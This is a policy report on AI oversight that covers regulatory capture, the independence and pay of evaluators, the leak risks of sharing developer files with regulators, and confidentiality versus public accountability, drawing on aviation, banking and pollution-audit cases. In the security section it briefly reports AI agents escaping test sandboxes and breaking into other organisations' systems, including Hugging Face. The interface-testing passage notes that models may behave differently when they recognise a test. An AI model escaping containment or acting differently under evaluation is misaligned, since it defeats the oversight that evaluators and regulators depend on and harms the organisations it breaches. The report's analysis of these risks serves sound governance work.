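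### How AI companies have influenced policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry shapes AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions people discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The study collected opinions and did not measure how often companies succeeded. It also predates the binding state laws and the companies' recent calls for federal rules.

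The AI industry's political spending has since grown. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, according to its disclosures. Anthropic spent a similar amount in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, though that figure covers all its business. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

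The companies are paying for opposing campaigns, so they don't have one common interest that a regulator could serve. The spending shows that companies are trying to influence policy, but under Carpenter and Moss's standard, proving capture would also require evidence that the spending moved a particular rule away from the public interest.

Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence, because it can be compared with the company's earlier position. In June Anthropic published a framework that recommended exploring a licensing system for evaluators, and recommended government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. In October it confirmed that it was circulating a federal bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CNA reports that under the draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department,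 and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions from policy specialists. Bores considered the draft weaker than the June framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law. Charlie Bullock, who had called the draft reasonable overall, objected that without licensing, evaluators would compete to sell developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He also defended the draft's limits on halting orders, because a president hostile to one company could abuse such orders. Anthropic says the bill puts its framework into law.

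In its October draft, the company asks for less outside control than it recommended in June on points that affect its own business. But lobbying for a bill isn't capture, and Congress hasn't adopted this one. For now, the draft is more likely to influence the agenda, since a finished text from a respected company gives busy legislators a starting point.

California's SB 813, a law on standards for AI auditors, shows that a company's endorsement can prove little. When an Assembly committee analysed the bill in July, its registered supporters included safety advocates and charities but no frontier developer, and the trade group TechNet opposed it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane announced the company's support around the time Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, according to The Straits Times. A company that endorses a bill so late may simply want to be seen supporting something that has already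 succeeded.

The clearest testimony about pressure concerns evaluators. CalMatters reported that at a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard evaluators say they must be careful if they want to be let back in. METR has historically relied on donations and not charged developers for evaluations, so fees don't explain this pressure. Developers have influence even over evaluators they don't pay, because they control access to their models.

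Developers also control which employees talk to evaluators. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, remaining staff may now be less willing to speak to evaluators.

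### Private oversight under a government licence

Some people would have the government license private organisations to do much of the regulator's work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a detailed version of this idea. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813.

Under his plan, a public commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, undergo a yearly audit and receive a certificate. The certificate would protect it from damages claims by people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission would audit the private bodies and could revoke their licences.

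Ball argues that private bodies could hire specialists and adopt new technology faster than a government agency, and that rival bodies would discover better methods. He also worries about capture by groups outside the AI industry, which gets less attention. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all want to slow down AI products that compete with them, as the railways Stigler studied did with trucks, and a single powerful agency would give them one place to lobby.

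Developers may choose the most lenient body. Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a body's licence, every developer the body had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful developer would then avoid a body with careless clients. This works only if companies believe that the commission would revoke a licence. Officials might hesitate if a body had certified most of the leading developers, because revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once. Prosecutors faced a similar difficulty after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Only four firms were left to audit most large American companies, which made it harder to threaten any of the four with closure.

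American banking shows what can happen when companies choose their regulator and pay its costs. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. The office got 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Congress abolished the office two years later. Being a government agency was not enough to protect it from capture.

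SB 813 is more cautious than Ball's plan. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analysed the bill before its final passage, a state commission would write voluntary standards and criteria for recognising auditors. Passing an audit would be relevant evidence in a lawsuit but would not decide it. Two of the seven commissioners would come from businesses that develop or use AI, and another would be an accountant with experience of auditing AI, whose profession hopes to sell such audits. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough to write standards for every use of AI. The commission must therefore set up working groups, but companies will supply much of the expertise in them, which creates the same risk of capture.

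### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration has long let manufacturers' employees carry out some safety checks on its behalf. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, and commercial flying became very safe under this system. But the two 737 MAX crashes show how it can fail.

By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The design included new flight-control software, which later pushed down the noses of the two planes that crashed. Boeing presented the software as a modification of an existing system, then made it considerably more powerful during development. The FAA engineers responsible for certifying it did not receive a revised safety assessment, so the agency approved software it did not fully understand.

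Some Boeing employees did safety work on the FAA's behalf. A House committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who responded reported potential undue pressure and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on safety questions after Boeing objected. Congress contributed to these problems by telling the FAA to delegate more of its work.

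In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and made it illegal for companies to interfere with them. It also restricted the FAA from delegating certification of new safety-critical features until the agency has checked the main assumptions behind them.

Independent evaluators of AI models don't work for the developer, so they start from a better position than Boeing's staff. But the FAA had decades of engineering standards to hold Boeing to, while evaluators are still arguing about what their tests show, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. When the right answer is uncertain, an evaluator can soften a conclusion without saying anything false. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government should do the evaluating itself at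 first and hand over work gradually as a healthy private market develops. The government would also need to keep enough specialists afterwards to notice when an evaluator was wrong.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|
| State assigns evaluators | Developers choosing a lenient one | Officials could favour or punish a developer through their choice |
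| Levy on all developers | Developers threatening to stop paying | Lobbying over the size of the levy |
| Cooling-off period before changing sides | Officials courting a future employer | Fewer specialists willing to join |
| Rotation | Loyalty built up over years | New evaluators must learn the company's systems |
| Rival reviewers | One evaluator keeping quiet | More staff, and more people with access to secrets |

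The best evidence for the first two comes from pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team check some of their readings. Later they also paid the auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

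The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Still, an AI regulator could copy the experiment's design by assigning evaluators, paying them from a pool and having a second group repeat a sample of the tests. California's expert panel recommended in November that the state license auditors and consider assigning them. It also proposed a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would fund public computing, and the surcharge would make audits more expensive. A levy based on revenue would raise money without discouraging audits.

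Rules that assign evaluators to companies can be difficult to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board to assign credit-rating agencies to new securities, because issuers had been able to shop for good ratings before the financial crisis. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan.

Evidence on regulators who leave for industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that many Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for private practice had enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their skill. A long ban on such moves might therefore deter good recruits without preventing much capture. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping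 recent industry employees off the boards of private regulators, and capping the proportion of staff who come from industry. Barring staff from deciding matters that involve a recent employer would have fewer drawbacks than a ban on hiring from industry.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that groups of government evaluators and outside experts respond to reports of danger. Technical staff from AI developers would take turns serving in these groups, but would step aside when their own company was involved. This would give the groups current knowledge without letting a company judge itself. A company's rivals might still judge it, and they could gain from treating it harshly, so members who don't work for developers would need to hold a majority.

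None of the remedies works if a developer can refuse an evaluator it dislikes. More than 200 researchers signed a letter in September asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and to let the evaluators control what they publish. A law could make that access compulsory and require developers to explain any exclusion to the regulator beforehand. Evaluators could then expect to be readmitted after publishing an unwelcome finding.

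## Does telling the government more make leaks and spying more likely?

Evaluators with staff-level access to a model and officials with complete files on it can judge it better, but each of them is another target for thieves. The added risk depends on what they hold, how many of them hold it and how well they protect it.

### What a regulator needs and what a thief wants

A regulator might ask a developer for six kinds of information. The table rates each by how much it would help oversight and how much damage its theft would do. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured either.

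| Information | Use for oversight | Damage if stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Moderate: officials need to test the model but rarely need the file | Very high: a thief could run the model without safeguards |
| Training methods | Low for most decisions, higher for predicting the next model | High: a rival or hostile state could build a similar model sooner |
| Dangerous-capability test results | Very high | Low for scores, high for transcripts that contain working attacks or recipes |
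| Security arrangements | High: theft of the weights defeats most other safeguards | High: they show an intruder where to start |
| Incident logs | Very high: they give early warning | High until the developer fixes the flaw, then moderate |
| Safety plans | High: officials can hold the developer to them | Low: American state laws already make large developers publish them |

Officials can usually do without a model's weights, the most dangerous thing a developer could share with them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on rented computers, train away its refusals and pass on copies, and no court can get them back. To learn what the model can do, officials need to question it, which doesn't require a copy of the weights.

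Test results and incident logs are more useful to an official deciding whether to order a halt, and much of the danger in them comes from details that the decision doesn't require. Suppose a test finds that novices using a model complete eight of ten steps towards making a pathogen, compared with three without it. The official needs those two numbers and an account of how the testers got them, but not the eight answers, which are what a thief would want.

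Security arrangements are harder to split up in this way. An official can't judge the risk of theft without knowing who can access the model weights and how the company monitors that access, and an intruder would want the same information. It is safer for a regulator to read this material without keeping a copy.

A log that describes a flaw helps attackers mainly before the developer fixes the flaw, so a law can require a brief notice within hours and the technical details after the fix.

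### How the risk grows with each copy

Suppose n holders each keep a copy of the same document, and each leaks it with probability p in a given year, independently of the others. Each holder avoids a leak with probability 1−p, and all of them avoid one with probability (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1−p)^n

If each organisation holding a piece of information has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 2 per cent with one holder, about 10 per cent with five and 33 per cent with twenty. Five is realistic, because in 2028 a developer might have to describe the same incident to California, New York, Illinois, the European Commission and an outside auditor.

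One office that keeps a document for five years runs the same 10 per cent risk as five offices that each keep it for one year, so deleting files early reduces the risk as much as sharing them with fewer offices.

A developer can lose a document to leaks or spying even if it never shares it with the government. If that chance is 5 per cent, sharing the document with a regulator that has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing it raises the total chance of loss only to 6.9 per cent.

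The formula assumes that the holders fail independently, but they often buy the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them. At the extreme, if twenty holders either all leak or all stay secure, the chance of a leak is 2 per cent instead of 33 per cent. This lowers the risk for a single document that they all hold, because the first leak causes most of the harm. It does not help a regulator that keeps different files from every developer, because one intrusion can expose all the files.

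AI testing may already have a shared weak point. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from tests and got into other organisations' systems. Mondaq's *The Attacker Is The AI Now* reports links between all four companies' incidents and one testing firm, Irregular. Nobody stole files from Irregular in these cases, but a breach at a firm that works for several developers could expose them all at once.

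Some holders of the information are also more likely to be breached than others. If four holders each have a 1 per cent risk of a breach and a fifth has a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one breach is 13.5 per cent. Bringing the fifth up to the others' standard cuts it to 4.9 per cent, so improving the weakest holder can do more than removing a careful one. A holder's risk also depends on what it holds, since a database of every developer's security plans would attract more capable attackers than any single plan. Records of past breaches are a poor guide to the risk because they include only the breaches somebody noticed.

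### What thieves have taken from governments

Until 2023, American chemical plants with dangerous stocks filed security plans with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would also carry out shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. In January 2024, an intruder got into the online tool that held the plans. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a webshell, a program for running commands remotely, on a remote-access device made by Ivanti. The tool also held lists of each plant's chemicals, assessments of its weaknesses, and personal details of people the government had checked for terrorist ties.

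CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied anything or got beyond the device. The agency had encrypted the files and kept the keys where the intruder could not get them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA still could not rule out theft and that it notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people.

CISA knew about the danger, because four days before the intrusion began it had ordered other federal agencies to deal with flaws in the same Ivanti product. It also no longer needed most of the files for their original purpose, since the law behind the chemical programme had lapsed the previous July. Encryption probably limited the damage, but deleting the files would have removed the risk. Holding less data can also make it harder to warn people after a breach. CISA had never collected addresses for the people it vetted, so it had to ask the plants to warn them.

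The best-known theft of data from the US government was in 2015, at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), its human-resources agency. According to Office of Rep. Wittman's *OPM Data Breach FAQs* (2015), the agency found in April that someone had taken 4.2 million personnel records, and in June that the intruders had also reached background-investigation files covering 21.5 million people. In September, OPM (2015) raised its count of stolen fingerprints from about 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

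A House committee reported the following year that the intruders had logged in with a contractor's stolen credentials. Hackers had earlier taken manuals describing the agency's computer systems, so the theft of a security document can matter more than its contents suggest. The Press Herald explained that a foreign intelligence service could use the background files, which included details about relatives and friends, to recruit spies. An AI regulator could also hold files on people. The EU now has a tool for technology workers to report violations confidentially, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. A list of the workers who used it would interest foreign spies as well as the workers' employers.

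The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is a closer parallel because it holds confidential information about companies' weaknesses. In April 2025 it told bank executives that an intruder had read staff emails through a service account with administrator privileges (OCC 2025). According to Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack*, the breach involved more than 100 accounts and more than 150,000 emails and began in June 2023. The agency noticed it about 20 months later, in February 2025.

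Many banks learned of the breach from the press, according to S&P Global. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then stopped sending the agency information electronically. Citigroup kept doing so, reportedly because of existing oversight conditions, according to The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*. A regulator that fails to protect files may therefore receive less information, at least from companies that are free to withhold it.

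In October 2026 attackers got into systems at the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. The Commission detected them on 22 October but acknowledged the attack only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. The attackers used a publicly available AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, which searches for weaknesses in computer systems. The Commission later confirmed the theft of names and email addresses from EU Academy, its online training site, according to IT Masters Mag's *Comisión Europea confirma ciberataque asistido por AI* (2026). Systems for payslips and medical claims also went offline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026).

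The attack shows that attackers can get into the institution that collects developers' files. It is not evidence that those files have leaked, because these systems had nothing to do with AI oversight. If tools like ARTEX make such attacks cheaper, p will rise for every holder, including the developers.

### What AI companies have lost

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and reached some of its internal datasets and service credentials. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* (2026) explains that the agents had first moved through OpenAI's own research systems to find a machine with internet access.

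AI companies have also lost models and confidential information through hacking, leaks and employee theft. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took design details of its technology. The public learned of it more than a year later from the *New York Times*. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone posted them online within about a week. In 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

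Both leaks of weights came from outsiders the company had given the model to. That supports the worry that sharing weights with more people makes leaks more likely, though Meta shared its weights far more widely than a regulator would.

These cases can't show whether companies or governments guard secrets better. American agencies must tell Congress about major breaches, while companies can often stay silent when someone steals their technology, as OpenAI did. Governments have also rarely held frontier models' weights, so they have had few opportunities to lose them.

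### Learning without keeping a copy

Regulators can learn a great deal without storing sensitive files, but each way of doing so leaves something they can't check.

| Method | What officials can't check |
|---|---|
| Inspection at the company | What happens between visits, and anything they don't know to ask for |
| Evaluators embedded at the company | Projects and systems closed to them |
| Testing through a controlled interface | How the developer trained the model, and whether it runs the same version elsewhere |
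| Reading files in a secure room | Results they would need to rerun or set beside another company's |
| Summaries | Whatever the developer left out |

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, checking vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile as they left the gate. The inspectors could confirm that no banned missiles were leaving, without learning how the factory made its other missiles. That worked partly because a missile is hard to hide. Engineers can copy or rename an AI model in minutes, so occasional visits are better for checking locks, access records and staff accounts than for finding an undeclared model.

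Embedded evaluators would see more than formal reports contain, because people who work in the building hear about abandoned tests and colleagues' doubts, which seldom reach a report. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. But developers don't show every employee all their secrets, and the promise doesn't specify which employee's access the evaluators will get. Evaluators also remember what they learn, so each one still adds to the number of people who know a developer's secrets.

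Testing through an interface means sending the model questions and reading its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The results can mislead if the developer supplies a version with stronger safeguards than the one its staff use, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Information can also leak to the developer, which can usually see the government's questions if it runs the interface. Questions about nuclear weapons may themselves be secret. Since 2024 the US nuclear security agency has dealt with this by testing Anthropic's Claude on classified systems. That may require a copy of the model outside the developer's network, so a complete ban on government copies could rule out some of the most important tests.

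Britain's experience with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei shows the limits of reviewing code in a secure room. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the source code of the company's equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because reviewers couldn't confirm that the code they read was the code running in British phone networks.

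An AI regulator could close much of that gap with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the weights changes the string. The developer would give officials the string for the model they tested, and an inspector could later recompute it from the model in use. A thief who broke into the regulator would get only 64 characters, from which nobody can rebuild the weights. The method proves only that two files match, so it can't be used to check the tools, instructions and filters around the model. Each round of further training also produces a new string.

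Summaries are easy to produce, and a regulator can make them more trustworthy by checking some of them. If a developer has misstated one summary in ten and inspectors compare 20 random ones with the originals on its premises, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one misstatement. The calculation uses the same formula as for leaks, with p = 10 per cent and n = 20, but here a larger n helps the regulator.

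All of this takes more staff than storing files does. Before the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission later added 38 people, but an office of that size can't keep teams inside every developer.

### What the European Union asks for and must protect

On 24 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. The office sent separate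 requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

Companies are legally required to answer. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and a company that ignores one gets a second before it faces a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that fines also apply to incomplete or misleading answers. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, including how they had changed their security, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

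Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and must delete it once they no longer need it. Their duty of confidentiality covers trade secrets and source code. The article also restricts how European authorities share confidential information with each other and with regulators abroad.

These rules cover how many holders a file has and how long they keep it. They are vaguer about p, because the article doesn't define adequate security. That matters because, after its August requests, the Commission may now hold several leading developers' descriptions of how they protect their weights, and it found intruders in its own systems less than two months after asking for them. It could have had officials read the most detailed answers at the companies and kept only their conclusions.

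The AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories of an open letter that Uuk describes make the opposite complaint, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Officials could do much of this through interfaces and visits, so it needn't require larger files in Brussels.

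### Can regulators make developers more secure?

A developer whose weights are stolen suffers a commercial loss, but most of the harm falls on the public if a criminal or a hostile state uses them. Without regulation, developers therefore have reason to spend too little on security, and a regulator can make them spend more. In the earlier example, the developer had a 5 per cent yearly risk and the regulator added 2 per cent. If the regulator's demands cut the developer's risk to below about 3 per cent, the combined risk is lower than the original 5 per cent. If they cut it to 2 per cent, the combined risk is 4 per cent. That could fall to almost 2 per cent if officials check security on the premises and take nothing sensitive away.

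Current rules only partly protect against leaks and spying. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but sets no minimum standard. The EU's requests at least let officials compare companies' protections.

British bank supervisors test security more directly. Since 2014, under a scheme called CBEST, approved security firms have attacked banks' live systems by agreement, using the methods of real criminals and spies. The supervisor learns whether the defences work, which a written plan can't prove. Testers could do the same for AI developers by trying to reach a dummy file stored alongside the weights. Their report would be dangerous if it leaked before the company had fixed the holes, so the company could keep it until then.

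Compulsory standards can create a new weakness. If every developer installs the same approved product, one flaw in it exposes them all, as the Ivanti flaws exposed many organisations at once. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring a result, such as keeping testers away from the dummy file, and letting companies choose how to achieve it.

The same tests should apply to the regulator. An AI agency could have outsiders attack its systems every year and be required to tell developers about a breach within days. The American banks waited about two months for their letter, and until it came they could not know that someone else might have learned their weaknesses.

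## How can oversight be confidential and still answer to the public?

When a regulator keeps developers' files confidential, voters, journalists and most legislators can't see them either. If the regulator never halts a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing wrong, missed something, settled a problem quietly or gave in to a company.

Officials have good reasons for secrecy. Some of what developers tell them would help rivals, attackers or thieves if it became public. Engineers and officials may also speak less frankly, and companies may report less, if they expect the public to read what they say.

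Each of these reasons covers only part of the information a regulator holds. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company loses little when the public learns something its competitors already know. Officials can also describe a risk in general terms and hold back the details of a flaw until the companies that can fix it have been told. Bommasani and colleagues believe that individual AI companies, and the industry as a whole, could be more open without sacrificing other aims. In 2024 an index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 47 per cent for what they disclosed about risks and 31 per cent for what they disclosed about reducing them. The scores show that companies could publish more, though they may have good reason to withhold some of the missing information.

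Economists have tested whether publishing discussions makes people less frank. In 1993 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after the change. Less experienced members prepared more thoroughly afterwards but also became more inclined to agree with the others. The researchers judged that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of open disagreement. Because members knew the transcripts would stay private for five years, the result supports delayed publication better than immediate publication.

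Companies also have an incentive to claim secrecy for too much information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade-secrecy claims among the problems of enforcing the EU's AI Act. An outsider therefore needs to see the full document and judge whether the company's secrecy claims are reasonable.

### What AI laws hide and what they publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer remove from its published safety framework and model reports whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But it doesn't have to send the full version to the state, so no official routinely checks what was removed.

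Californians can't use the state's public-records law to obtain reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of the risks from internal use, or whistleblowers' reports to the state. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government but doesn't have to. From 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. That report doesn't have to include what the office did about the incidents, so it could be accurate even if the office did nothing.

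An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments for models they use internally, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). To meet opponents' concerns, legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries for the state and dropped the requirement for outside audits. As a result, nobody independent has to check the summaries, even though outsiders know least about the models they describe.

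The EU's code of practice gives officials much more. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code must give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks. They must also provide an unredacted report on each model, unless a national security law requires cuts. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The public gets only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

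The code does give the public another source of information. Companies must give independent evaluators access to models already on the market, and normally can't delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, about six weeks. They can delay it longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

| | What officials receive | What the public receives | Who can check what the developer withheld |
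|---|---|---|---|
| California | The published documents, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Frameworks and model reports with redactions, and yearly anonymised totals | Nobody routinely |
| EU code of practice | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Summaries, where necessary to manage systemic risk | The AI Office |
| Voluntary federal testing in the US | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Whatever the developer or the agency chooses to release | Nobody routinely |

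A legislature could require publication, as California does, and also give officials full access, as the EU does. Officials could read the full versions at the company if storing copies seemed too risky.

Members of the public can also ask a government for its files. American federal agencies may refuse to release confidential business information, and the Supreme Court made refusal easier in 2019. The case began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked how much money each shop received from food stamps. For decades, courts had required evidence that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show Substantial Competitive Harm* (2019) explains, but the Supreme Court rejected that test. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), business information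 is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three of the nine justices, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He objected that people use the law to examine dealings between business and government, and shouldn't lose that ability "whenever government and business wish it so". Justice Neil Gorsuch replied for the majority that companies may need assurances of privacy before they will give the government vital information.

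If an AI developer shares an embarrassing test result with federal testers under a promise of secrecy, the result is probably confidential even if no rival could profit from it. Without the promise, the developer might not share it at all. A 2016 amendment may soften the ruling, because agencies can now withhold a record only if they foresee harm from releasing it. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which is close to Breyer's condition. EU law goes further towards openness. Before the Commission withholds a company's commercial information, it must weigh whether an overriding public interest justifies releasing it.

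### What bank examiners kept to themselves

Bank supervision is the most developed example of confidential oversight. American examiners rate each bank and tell it which problems it must fix, and neither side may publish the ratings or findings without the agency's permission. The main reason is that depositors who learn of the examiners' concerns may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail.

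The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review by staff who had not supervised the bank. In the review's opening letter, Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve, 2023).

The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners saw weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no finding about them during those examinations. They issued one in November 2022 and planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished the downgrade. The Federal Reserve had sent the bank 54 findings since 2019. When the bank failed, 31 supervisory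 warnings were open, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* found that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did too little to make it promptly fix the risks they did identify. It attributes this to factors including the resources given to supervising the bank, a habit of seeking consensus and collecting more evidence while the bank's condition worsened, and a change in supervisory policy. Outsiders could not have challenged any of this at the time, because they didn't know how many warnings the bank had received or how long it had left them unresolved.

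They could have seen the danger itself in the bank's accounts for the end of 2022, which showed unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it meant to hold to maturity, against shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. Secrecy therefore hid the supervisors' performance more than the bank's condition.

Naming the bank in 2022 might have made it repair its finances sooner, or it might only have brought the run forward. Publishing anonymous figures would have been safer. If the Fed had reported how many warnings at large banks were more than a year old, and how often its examiners had taken stronger action, legislators could have asked why stronger action was so rare. Some investors would still have tried to guess which banks had the most old warnings.

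The public knows about the warnings because the Fed released more than two dozen normally secret documents after the failure. Other reviews followed. Federal law requires an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, to review any bank failure that costs the deposit insurance fund a material sum, and the Fed's inspector general published its report in September 2023. GAO examined whether the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had adequate procedures for pressing their concerns, and considered triggers other than low capital that would force regulators to act early. These reviews could not help the bank's depositors, but they could improve the supervision of other banks.

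The case for secrecy is weaker for AI than for banks in one respect. A published warning can make a bank fail, but it doesn't make a model more dangerous unless it helps somebody exploit the flaw. An AI regulator could announce that it had warned a developer and set a deadline for a fix, then later report whether the developer had met it, without revealing the technical details. The developer might lose customers, but only because they had learned something relevant about its product.

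### What happens when bank regulators publish

Some parts of bank supervision are public, such as the results of stress tests, in which a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The Fed first published results for individual banks in 2009. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found that investors had already worked out which banks would need more capital, but not how much. Shares fell at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected.

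Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner studied later tests and found that the results moved share prices and trading volumes, especially for riskier banks. They saw no sign that outside analysts did less of their own work because the Fed published its conclusions. This matters for AI because people might worry that official results would discourage independent testing.

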